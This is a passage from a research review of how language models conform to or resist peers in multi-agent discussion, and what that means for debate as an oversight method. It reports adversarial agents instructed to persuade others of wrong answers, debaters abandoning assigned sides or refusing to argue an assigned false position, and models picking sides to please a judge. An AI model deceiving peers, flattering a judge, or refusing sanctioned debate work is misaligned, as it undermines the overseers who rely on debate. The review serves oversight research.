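| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
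| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

Copies with at least one ally switched from wrong answers to correct ones more readily than from correct to wrong. Copies with no allies did the opposite, and those that saw four peers argue against their correct answer almost always abandoned it. Only 98 copies with correct answers were in that position, and they barely affect the average because isolation was rare in these groups. The result matters more for judged debate, where a debater never has an ally, although it faces only one opponent.

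The peers' reasoning reversed the pattern in the raw counts. Of the 487 copies that changed only after reading it, 166 went from correct to wrong and 146 from wrong to correct. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it too reflects how many answers of each kind were available to change. After reading the reasoning, models abandoned roughly 15 per cent of the correct answers that had survived the first two conditions, and corrected at least a quarter of the wrong answers that had survived them with a correct peer in view. Reading arguments therefore still did more good than harm per opportunity, but a bad argument can still mislead a model that has resisted a head count alone.

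Hao and colleagues tested how GPT-4o responds to bad arguments from a single peer. They selected 500 cases from questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead, told it that its earlier answer was the correct one, and had the peer give a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when the peer merely stated it, and 64.8 per cent when the peer also insisted that it was correct. The rate rose to 78.2 per cent when the peer gave generic text that resembled reasoning but didn't address the problem, and to 87.0 per cent when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

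The same material misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus less often, but plausible false arguments also worked best on them, at 37.2 and 54.4 per cent respectively. DeepSeek followed the empty reasoning less often than a bare answer. These figures are a poor guide to how often models yield in general, because Hao and colleagues chose the cases for susceptibility. The comparison between kinds of message is more informative, though the false arguments were also the longest messages.

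In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four peers were right. They took 250 questions on which GPT-4o had given a wrong answer and kept it when it reconsidered alone. They then showed it peers' answers without reasoning. With no correct peer, it then answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time. One correct peer raised this only to 14.0 per cent, but two raised it to 61.2 per cent and three to 89.2 per cent. In the main experiment, only 11.3 per cent of stable copies with wrong answers had a correct majority among their peers.

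### Why the studies disagree

Wynn and colleagues found that models switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse, while Hao and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ partly because the models' initial accuracy differed. On its own, GPT-4o-mini answered between 75 and 93 per cent of Wynn and colleagues' questions correctly, so it had many correct answers to lose. Hao and colleagues tracked only the questions that had caused disagreement, where 37 per cent of first answers were correct.

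Suppose that discussion always leads models to abandon 10 per cent of their correct answers and fix 20 per cent of their wrong ones. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct at the start, the models lose 8 correct answers and gain 4. If 37 are correct, they lose about 4 and gain about 13. Discussion looks harmful in the first case and helpful in the second, even though the models abandon correct answers at the same rate in both.

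The experiments also differ in ways that probably affect the rates themselves. Wynn and colleagues used weaker models, often grouped with even weaker ones, and ran a second round in which more correct answers were lost. Hao and colleagues used identical copies of a stronger model and stopped after one round. They also controlled for changes a model makes when it reconsiders alone, but this can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the changes GPT-4o made alone did more good than harm. Outside the main sample, their evidence on whether flips help more often than they harm is weak. Beneficial flips were at least as common as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried, but they could rule out an even split only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

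Scripted peers allow a cleaner comparison because the experimenter decides what they say. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. The models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, against 15.6 per cent when the peers were split. They corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers when all six peers were right, against 32.7 per cent when the peers were split. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

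Qu and colleagues' baseline exaggerates the contrast, however. In the split condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most votes. Switching to peers who are all wrong is therefore a bigger change than switching to peers who are all right. The final rates of 62.9 and 51.5 per cent are much closer together than the increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer without an explanation doesn't help the model solve them.

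Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters against unanimous groups. The models switched answers more often when the group was right, but wrong groups still made them abandon most of their correct answers on the two harder datasets, GPQA and SimpleQA. On MMLU, wrong groups overturned 22.8 per cent of correct answers, while correct groups fixed 59.6 per cent of wrong ones. The corresponding figures were 54.8 and 70.0 per cent on GPQA, and 71.0 and 94.3 per cent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts.

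A single wrong peer overturned 11.2 per cent of correct answers on MMLU, 36.5 per cent on GPQA and 42.5 per cent on SimpleQA. Lucky guesses inflate these rates because models abandon them more easily than answers they know. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separately examined answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Unanimous groups still overturned 14.7 per cent of those on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA.

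In this sample, a model's size did not predict how often it conformed, but its accuracy did, with more accurate models conforming less on MMLU and GPQA. The link was even stronger across the 57 subjects in MMLU, where the correlation between the models' average accuracy and their conformity was −0.92. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that models yield most where they cannot check the answer themselves. Peers who expressed certainty were less persuasive than peers who simply stated an answer, while peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

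An earlier benchmark, BenchForm, found a clearer advantage for large models. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or careful reading. A model answers them alone first and, in other versions, after six scripted peers have answered. When the peers were wrong, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters lost 95.3 per cent of its correct answers, while the version with 72 billion lost 28.9 per cent. GPT-4o lost 24.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters lost 10.0 per cent. But BenchForm counts any switch to a wrong answer as conformity and has no condition in which the model answers alone a second time, so the peers may not have caused all of these losses.

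BenchForm also gives the peers a track record. When the peers had been right in earlier rounds but were wrong in the last one, five large models lost an average of 31.3 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 23.5 per cent when the peers had no track record. When the peers had been wrong earlier but were right in the last round, the loss rose to 47.2 per cent. In that case, the models rejected answers they would have given on their own, apparently because they had learned to distrust the peers.

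### The speaker-free floor

All of these experiments assume that a model changes its answer because someone disagrees with it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by presenting wrong answers with and without a speaker. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six lines stating a wrong answer, and answered again. In one version, the lines had no speaker and read "The answer is B." In others, they were attributed to numbered people, named peers or a panel of expert professors. The wrong answer was always the one the model had given the highest probability after the correct one.

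| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six statements with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six statements from named peers | 66.8% |
| Six statements from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5 per cent the "speaker-free floor". Adding expert speakers raised it by 12.9 points, while adding ordinary people didn't raise it. Rewording each line barely changed the floor, but naming an option that didn't exist cut the losses of correct answers to 15.2 per cent. The models were therefore responding to the answer itself, not just to extra text.

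A model could take an unattributed line in its prompt for a message from the user or an answer key, so it may still be responding to a perceived speaker. Hu and Qu reply that the effect persists when the text clearly isn't anyone's opinion. The models still abandoned 67.7 per cent of their correct answers when the wrong answer appeared in what looked like a corrupted log file, and a retrieved reference was as persuasive as the expert panel. Hu and Qu interpret this as models treating any stated answer as evidence and giving it more weight when it looks authoritative.

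Much of what these experiments count as conformity may therefore not be conformity. Hao and colleagues' control doesn't rule this out, because a copy that reconsiders alone sees no competing answer. Some of their 960 cases may have occurred because the model saw another answer, not because a peer gave it. This distinction does little to ease the safety concern, because a debate opponent also repeats a competing answer, and a model that yields to repetition could yield to a single opponent. However, Hu and Qu's models were small and had to choose immediately, without working through the question.

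### What discussion adds to a second try

Discussion can improve individual answers without improving the majority vote any more than reconsidering alone does. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9 to 42.2 per cent when the copies reconsidered alone, and to 45.9 per cent when they read their peers' reasoning. But the accuracy of the majority vote over all 4,900 questions rose from 76.22 to 77.35 per cent in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57 per cent more tokens, the units of text by which model use is priced.

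Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave difficult mathematics and science questions to teams of ten identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Over three rounds, the copies either read one another's answers and reasoning or revised their own work alone. Teams were more accurate when the copies worked alone in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in four, although the test reported for one of those four compares discussion with a third condition. Discussion also used more than twice as many tokens in every case.

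In that third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. On the mathematics questions, Qwen teams scored 63.2 per cent after reading this irrelevant material, 61.0 per cent after working alone and 58.8 per cent after reading their peers' work on the same problem. Qwen copies that read their peers' work corrected 18.8 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9 per cent of their correct ones, yet their teams still did worse than teams whose copies worked alone. The harm was more obvious with Ministral, whose copies abandoned correct answers 70 per cent of the time on the mathematics questions. Its team accuracy fell from 48.3 per cent when the copies worked alone to 20.7 per cent.

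Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to copies adopting the most popular answer. They point out that at least one copy often had the correct answer when the team's vote was wrong. On the science questions, at least one Llama copy was right 69.3 per cent of the time, but the team was right only 45.0 per cent. With ten copies and four options, though, at least one copy will often be right by luck. The copies also saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have left out the part that would have changed their answers. The results are strong evidence against running discussions this way with small models, but weaker evidence about how models respond to a complete argument.

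### Making models resist without making them deaf

To reduce conformity, Hao and colleagues told the copies most likely to adopt a peer's answer to think for themselves. They predicted which copies these would be from information available before the discussion, such as a copy's confidence and how many of its peers agreed with it. Given one copy that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, the predictor ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. A similar predictor for harmful adoption alone was right about 66 per cent of the time.

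Hao and colleagues then prompted the riskiest fifth to be more independent. Harmful adoption in that group fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1 points, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select copies that were already correct, the same approach raised accuracy in the riskiest fifth by 14.6 points. Independence therefore helps a model that is right, but selecting such models this way requires an answer key, which isn't available outside an experiment.

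Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five prompts that ask for an immediate answer. A prompt can change how much weight a model gives its peers, but it can't help the model identify which peers are right. The best of the earlier methods, which asks a model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of correct answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. One of Hussain and Nielbo's own prompts, which asked the model to decide on the merits and favour neither the majority nor its previous answer, raised the first share by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 10.7.

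Asking models to reason through the question before answering worked better on MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. There it raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and openness to correct ones by 9.6. It made no clear difference on subjects that mostly require recall, and it brought the usual trade-off on GPQA, where the models seldom reached correct answers. These results call for some caution because Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, although an independent rater who saw only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

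In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal generated branching dialogues between models about questions with known answers, then used them to train models to accept persuasion toward correct answers and resist persuasion toward wrong ones. Models trained only to resist became worse at accepting corrections, while those trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Persuasion-balanced training, which combines both goals, did best on a mixture of good and bad persuasion.

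The training also helped when a stronger and a weaker model discussed trivia and commonsense questions. Before it, the pair's accuracy depended heavily on which model presented its answer first. Afterwards, the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's accuracy. The method still requires training questions with known answers, so using it for debates that no human can check would mean trusting the skill to carry over from easier questions to harder ones.

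## Models that keep defending a wrong answer

A model may defend a wrong answer because it judges the answer correct, because someone told it to, or because it rarely changes any answer it has given. These causes can look the same in a transcript, but they affect judged debate differently. A dishonest debater's job is to argue for the false answer until the end, so its persistence is part of the design. Mistaken judgments matter most when debaters choose their own sides, because both may then defend the same wrong answer. A general reluctance to change answers would hurt peer debate, which works only if participants correct each other, but it could help an honest debater keep defending the true answer.

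### Wrong and sincere

Hussain and Nielbo tested how models responded to unanimously correct peers after making sincere mistakes. On MMLU, the models failed to adopt about two in five corrections. Models that were more accurate on their own tended to accept fewer corrections, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.42 on MMLU and −0.32 on GPQA, across 23 models). It may also reflect the questions, since a strong model's few remaining errors are probably on questions where the wrong answer is unusually plausible.

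Not all of these refusals are stubbornness. The peers asserted an answer, and a model that can't check an assertion has some reason to keep its own answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) comes closer to showing stubbornness, because the models in its experiments resisted part of the feedback that another model gave on their attempts at a problem. The experiments ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest improvements, and the cause remains unknown.

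In a peer debate, the group can miss the right answer if a model sincerely rejects a correction. This does less harm in a judged debate, because the judge can rule against a debater that never admits its mistake, although a concession would have made the judge's task easier.

### Told to argue for a falsehood

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model keeps defending a wrong answer when told to. Three agents answered a question on their own, revised their answers over two further rounds and then voted. One of them, the adversary, had been given a wrong answer and told to convince the others of it. The experimenters repeated this instruction after each round so that the other agents would not win the adversary over. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a model would defend a falsehood without reminders.

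The questions came from the datasets MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and SCALR (US Supreme Court cases). The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage-point change in the accuracy of the group's vote between the first and last rounds. The second is the percentage-point change in the share of other agents that gave the adversary's answer.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | SCALR |
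|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

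Every model except GPT-4o lost accuracy on every dataset, by 8.6 to 29.6 points, as more of the honest agents switched to the adversary's answer. In the GPT-4o groups, the honest agents moved away from the adversary's answer. This exception is hard to interpret because the adversary was apparently the same model as the rest of its group, so GPT-4o may have been harder to persuade or worse at arguing for something false.

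The voting rule increased the damage, because the adversary always casts one of the three votes for a wrong answer and needs to persuade only one other agent to get a majority. The honest agents' growing agreement with one particular wrong answer suggests that the adversary caused most of the damage. Some of it might have happened anyway, since Wynn and colleagues also saw the vote get worse in groups without an adversary.

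Extending the TruthfulQA debates to as many as nine rounds did not help. Amayuelas and colleagues found that agents who had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Adding honest agents raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the agents that one of them might be an adversary helped only some models.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are so old. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with larger models, again with three agents, but over five rounds. For the problems that every honest agent had initially solved, they counted how often at least one of those agents ended up with a wrong answer.

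| Honest agents and problems | No adversary | One agent an adversarial copy | Same, with one honest copy replaced by an honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, difficult mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| gpt-4.1, difficult mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| gpt-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

On mathematics problems, an adversarial copy did a lot of damage to Llama and hardly any to gpt-4.1. The comparison probably makes gpt-4.1 look slightly more resistant than it is, because a group with an adversary has only two honest agents who could go wrong, while a group without one has three. gpt-4.1 was clearly vulnerable on science problems, so its resistance varied by subject.

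Adding an honest agent of a different kind appeared to protect the group. However, Nilayam and colleagues count the new agent among the honest ones, so part of the improvement may come from replacing a fragile agent with a sturdier one.

They also gave groups of honest Llama agents a gpt-oss-120b peer that was either honest or adversarial. In the first round of discussion, the honest agents changed their answers about equally often, 42.2 per cent of the time with the honest peer and 44.2 per cent with the adversary. With the honest peer, 35.2 per cent of those changes ended in a wrong answer, compared with 90.0 per cent with the adversary. By the last round, the honest agents' accuracy was 71 per cent with the honest peer and 22 per cent with the adversary.

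This is worrying for an honest debater, whose opponent also keeps defending a wrong answer. But the Llama agents had no side to defend and lost nothing by switching.

### One strong advocate against several weak ones

Persistence might matter less than the quality of the arguments. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 2,500 debates on five contested issues such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Models argued for assigned sides, and after each of three turns a neutral listener, GPT-4o, picked the more persuasive side. None of the questions has an agreed right answer, so the experiment measures how much advocates sway a listener, not how models defend a known falsehood.

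A single larger model debating two smaller ones won 66.3 per cent of the turns when it argued for the motion and 57.8 per cent when it argued against it, an average of about 62 per cent. Against one smaller model, a larger model won about 67 per cent on average, so the second opponent reduced its share by only about 5 points.

Being in the majority helped when the models were equally strong. Two copies of a model won between 62 and 65 per cent of turns against one copy, averaged over both sides of the motion. Choi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation each factor explains once the other is set aside. The statistic was 0.167 for model strength and 0.068 for being in the majority. The "larger" models were small by current standards (GPT-4o-mini against GPT-3.5-turbo, for example), so the exact ratio probably won't hold for other pairs.

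If this pattern extends to factual questions, several weak honest agents would protect poorly against one capable liar. The debate proposal avoids this problem by setting two equally capable systems against each other, but equal ability doesn't guarantee that both will keep arguing. Choi and colleagues let debaters end a debate by declaring complete agreement with the other side, and some outnumbered or weaker debaters did so even though they had been told to defend their own stance.

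### Growing confidence on both sides

A debater that expects to win has little reason to concede. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides of six policy motions. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Since one side's win is the other's loss, accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. The average was 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches and 83.3 per cent after the last ones. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides finished with estimates above 75 per cent.

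Average confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the experimenters told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, average confidence started at 50.0 and still rose to 57.1. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win limited the increase to about 3 points.

The timing of the estimates may explain some of this. A model gave each estimate just after writing its own speech and before reading the opponent's reply, so its latest arguments were always unanswered. Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study of American college students whose estimates averaged around 65 per cent.

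The estimates measure how strongly a debater expects to win, not whether its position is true. A lawyer can expect to win a case without believing the client, and policy motions have no correct side. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't establish who had won, because their model judges disagreed with each other and sometimes contradicted their own verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models become more confident in false answers. It does show that opposition doesn't necessarily reduce a debater's confidence, which helps honest and dishonest debaters equally. Whether a judge mistakes this confidence for evidence is a separate question.

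### Answers that hardly move

Qian's committees used much newer models than most conformity research. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6, all of which reasoned before replying. Committees of two or three discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Members' friendly wording was a poor guide to whether they conformed. A member's final option matched its first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the committee.

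The members' written replies were far more flexible and depended heavily on the tone of the instructions. But even hostile instructions mostly produced qualified agreement or mild disagreement, and only 9 of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

The answers may have been stable because the members had little to argue about. Without any instruction on tone, they strongly agreed with 64.7 to 92.4 per cent of the messages they received. Qian therefore ran another test in which one member was privately told to oppose the message it was answering. The recipients replied much less agreeably, but changed their option in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in the original discussions.

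The opposing arguments did have some effect. Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement an average of 5.54 on a seven-point scale after reading a forced objection, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler. It supported its reasons less strongly but kept its conclusion. In the 55 sampled turns where a committee member strongly agreed with a peer's objection, the member switched options every time in committees from a single model family and 55 per cent of the time in mixed ones.

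Stating an answer may itself make a model more likely to stick to it. When Qwen3.8-27B was given only the question, it assigned its chosen option a probability of 45.9 per cent. Once the discussion included its own answer, that probability rose to 93.0 per cent, and later arguments barely changed it. Hu and Qu found that small models tend to favour any answer that appears in their prompt. A model's own earlier answer could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this directly. If it does, some conformity and some stubbornness would have the same cause.

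These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models naturally conform, which is supported by GPT-4o giving up nearly all its correct answers when four peers argued against it. But the experiments differ in many ways. Qian's questions have no right answer, so members had no error to discover, and keeping an answer was not a failure. The members also had fewer peers, often agreed from the start, and were newer models. Any of these differences could explain why members kept their answers, so it is too early to conclude that newer models have stopped conforming.

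The gap between wording and answers is also a concern for judged debate, because a judge normally sees only the arguments, whereas Qian could ask each member which option it still held. A debater that politely grants its opponent's points may appear to have conceded a case it would still defend if asked.

### When only one side moves

An invented example shows how much influence an opponent that never changes its answer can have. An agent starts out 90 per cent confident in the true answer to a question with two options, while its opponent gives that answer no chance. If the agent moves 30 per cent of the way toward the opponent's view each round, its confidence falls to 0.63, then 0.44, then 0.31, so it favours the wrong answer after two rounds. After t rounds its confidence is 0.9 × 0.7^t, which approaches zero, and starting with greater confidence only delays the fall.

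The party that never changes its answer determines the outcome, whether it is right or wrong. If the opponent always defends the truth and the agent starts with 10 per cent confidence in it, the agent's confidence rises to 37, 56 and 69 per cent.

This is a version of the DeGroot model, a standard model of opinion dynamics in which people repeatedly move toward the average of their neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back toward each person's original opinion. If the agent's new confidence each round is 70 per cent the result of the update above and 30 per cent its original view, its confidence against the liar now settles at about 0.53, just enough to keep the right answer. But an agent that starts out wrong and faces a truthful opponent settles at 0.47 and never accepts the correction. Making a model stick to its first answer makes it harder for both liars and truthful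 opponents to change that answer, much as Hussain and Nielbo found with prompts.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches how groups of language models behave. In both their experiments and their mathematics, one very stubborn and persuasive agent could take over a group, and agreeable agents were the most vulnerable. Making every agent more stubborn helped but made agreement harder to reach. They prefer to have agents adjust how much they trust each other during the discussion.

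A group can also settle on a bad answer even when no member is stubborn. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a small shared bias will come to dominate the group once conformity passes a threshold that depends on how strong the initial bias is and how random the models' answers are. Its experiments were consistent with this, and mixing different kinds of agents weakened the effect.

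Other papers describe limits of averaging models. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that in both standard versions, opinions can never move outside the range of the starting opinions. In the example, the agent could never become more than 90 per cent confident, however good an argument it found. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds that language models have biases unrelated to their starting opinions, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model does not capture without an extra term.

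The example leaves out even more of what matters in judged debate. The agent moves by 30 per cent whether its opponent offers a proof or repeats a slogan, although the content of a message made a large difference in Hao and colleagues' experiments. It also has no judge. A debater whose confidence has dropped to 0.31 may keep arguing for its side if the rules require it, and a judge may still find its case better.

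## What happens when each debater is assigned a side

Peer-debate experiments measure conformity by counting how often models change their answers. This measure doesn't work when sides are assigned, because a debater told to defend the answer "Alaska" has to defend it in every round and is never asked for a new answer. If the debater tends to yield to its opponent, that tendency can only show in its arguments, where it is harder to measure and where the judge will see it.

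Suppose again that Alaska is the right answer because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and that Bob invents an expedited passport service. Alice might concede that Bali is possible. She might hedge and call Alaska "probably" the safer choice. She might leave Bob's claim unanswered and describe the glaciers instead. Or she might drift toward his position by recommending Alaska now and Bali later, until they are both proposing nearly the same trip.

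An outright concession is easy to recognise, but a hedge may be an accurate report of doubt, and a missing rebuttal may be an oversight. Khan and colleagues give some idea of how much missing rebuttals matter. Their human judges got 12 per cent of debates wrong, and in 26 per cent of those, or about 3 per cent of all debates, the debater with the correct answer had not responded adequately to its opponent. Some of these debates had other faults too, and nothing indicates that the debaters kept quiet because they agreed.

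Nobody seems to have measured drift, but researchers guard against it. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues made each debater keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise say the same thing in different words. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that both debaters will faithfully argue against each other, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

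### What carries over from peer debate

A debater faces one opponent, so there is no majority pressure. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, unanimous groups overturned 1.5 to 2 times as many correct answers as a single wrong peer did. Removing the majority would therefore prevent only a third to a half of those reversals.

Assigning a side also removes the changes in answer that models make when someone merely repeats the question, because the prompt restates the debater's side. Such changes were a large part of the raw counts in Hao and colleagues' main experiment.

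A debater assigned a side still has no ally, but it is less isolated than GPT-4o was against four peers because it faces only one opponent. On hard questions, a single wrong peer often swayed models, unlike Asch's subjects, who were hardly affected by a lone opponent.

Plausible false arguments persuade models more than bare assertions do. This is probably the finding that transfers best to debate, because a debater assigned the false side is there to supply such arguments. Models also yielded most on questions where they could not check the answer, which are the questions people want debate for.

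Repetition could move a debater toward its opponent's answer or keep it on its own. Hu and Qu found that small models give weight to any answer stated in their prompt, and a debate transcript repeats the opponent's answer in every round. But it repeats the debater's own answer just as often, and Khan and colleagues put each debater's own arguments first in the transcript it read. In Qian's test, a model that could see its own earlier answer hardly moved from it. The two effects may roughly cancel out, but this is a guess.

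To test this directly, researchers could take questions on which a model changes its answer among peers, assign it the correct answer in a debate before a judge, and count how often it concedes. None of these experiments does that. The peer results are therefore decent evidence about what changes a model's answers, but they are poor evidence about how often a debater will concede.

### Debaters that argue against themselves

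The best evidence that debaters yield when assigned a side concerns the dishonest debater. Khan and colleagues report a "self-defeating bias" in their models, which often conceded when arguing for the incorrect answer, though they don't give a rate. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and by choosing the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which made the models less inclined to refuse. Their published results therefore come from debates in which they had already suppressed some of the conceding.

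Small informal projects written up on online forums describe the same thing. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each of 50 factual questions twice, swapping sides, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. On the mathematics and physics questions, where the prompts told the models to act as experts, both debaters sometimes abandoned their assigned answers midway or introduced answers that were not among the options. Some debaters assigned the wrong answer admitted it was wrong and proposed working out the right one together. Claude once told the human evaluator that it knew its instructions but, as a mathematician, could not defend an argument that was definitely wrong. Only 15 of the 50 questions were in these subjects, and there is no count of how often any of this happened.

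An earlier project found that GPT-4 undermined its own case by default when it had to defend wrong answers in abstract algebra, even when instructed not to deviate. A sequence of prompts almost eliminated this by having the model first answer the question honestly, then describe a mistake that could lead to the wrong answer, and finally write out the faulty solution as a confident student would. The model could evidently produce the false argument when asked to imitate someone else's error, so its earlier failures probably came from a tendency to avoid arguing falsely, not a lack of ability.

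All of these models are old, and the informal tests are far too small to estimate rates. But the test results match Khan and colleagues' finding that a prompt assigning a side does not reliably make a model hold it. They also suggest that the side that conceded was mostly the wrong one, which helps the judge. The cases where both debaters changed their answers are less reassuring, because one of them had started with the truth.

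### When the false side is not a lie

Most experiments test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie by assigning one debater a false answer and treating that debater as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that lying also requires believing that the claim is false. A debater that believes its wrong answer can argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one, because it faces none of the difficulty of lying.

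The objection is strongest when both debaters are copies of one model, because they presumably share their beliefs. The debater assigned the true answer believes what it argues if the model is right about the question, but if the model is wrong, that debater thinks it is defending a falsehood while its opponent is sincere. If arguing against one's beliefs is a handicap, it falls on the debater with the true answer exactly when the model is mistaken and oversight is most needed.

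When asked directly, the model Kenton and colleagues used as a debater chose the correct answer on 88 per cent of questions with a source text, 84 per cent of text questions without one and 71 per cent of questions with images. So in an estimated 12 to 29 per cent of their debates, the debater assigned the false answer was defending what the model would have said anyway.

They also split some of their results by whether the model's own answer was correct. Judges were more accurate when it was, as the objection predicts. However, questions that the debater model gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, an explanation Kenton and colleagues offer for a similar pattern in consultancy. The two explanations are hard to separate without comparing questions of equal difficulty.

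The accuracy measured with assigned sides is still a valid measure of how often a judge finds the truth when a given model argues both answers. But it does not show that the false side lost because the model was lying, and why that side lost matters for predicting what will happen with models that have different beliefs or lie more readily.

### Belief and persuasion

Carro and colleagues used questions without an agreed answer so that they could study belief separately from truth. They began with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and then answered paraphrased versions. The researchers took a model's most common answer as its belief and discarded every question on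 which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 questions.

Next, they described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with its belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend to convince that judge. For a model that put duty ahead of retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often chose the side that suited the judge, but they rarely departed from their earlier answers when the judge wasn't described. The difference was highly significant for every model, both in debate and in consultancy. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

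The prompt had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge and win, and picking the easier side is a sensible way to do that. So although the choice looks like sycophancy, it doesn't show that the models changed their minds. The result still matters for any protocol in which debaters choose their sides, because the choice shows which side a model expects the judge to accept, which may not be the side it believes.

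Each side had three turns per debate, and the prompts forbade conceding. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was instructed to be objective. Each model argued both for and against its own beliefs, and Carro and colleagues calculated a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings, which come from chess, estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. All four models earned higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy.

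Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the hypothesis that lying is harder, but the judge's own opinions may explain much of it. The judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85 per cent of debates, whoever was arguing. The four debaters seem to have had broadly similar moral priorities, and the judge may well have shared them. If so, a model arguing for its belief was usually arguing for what the judge already thought. Some of the positions are also hard to defend. For example, a debater assigned to argue that a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have will probably lose, whatever it believes.

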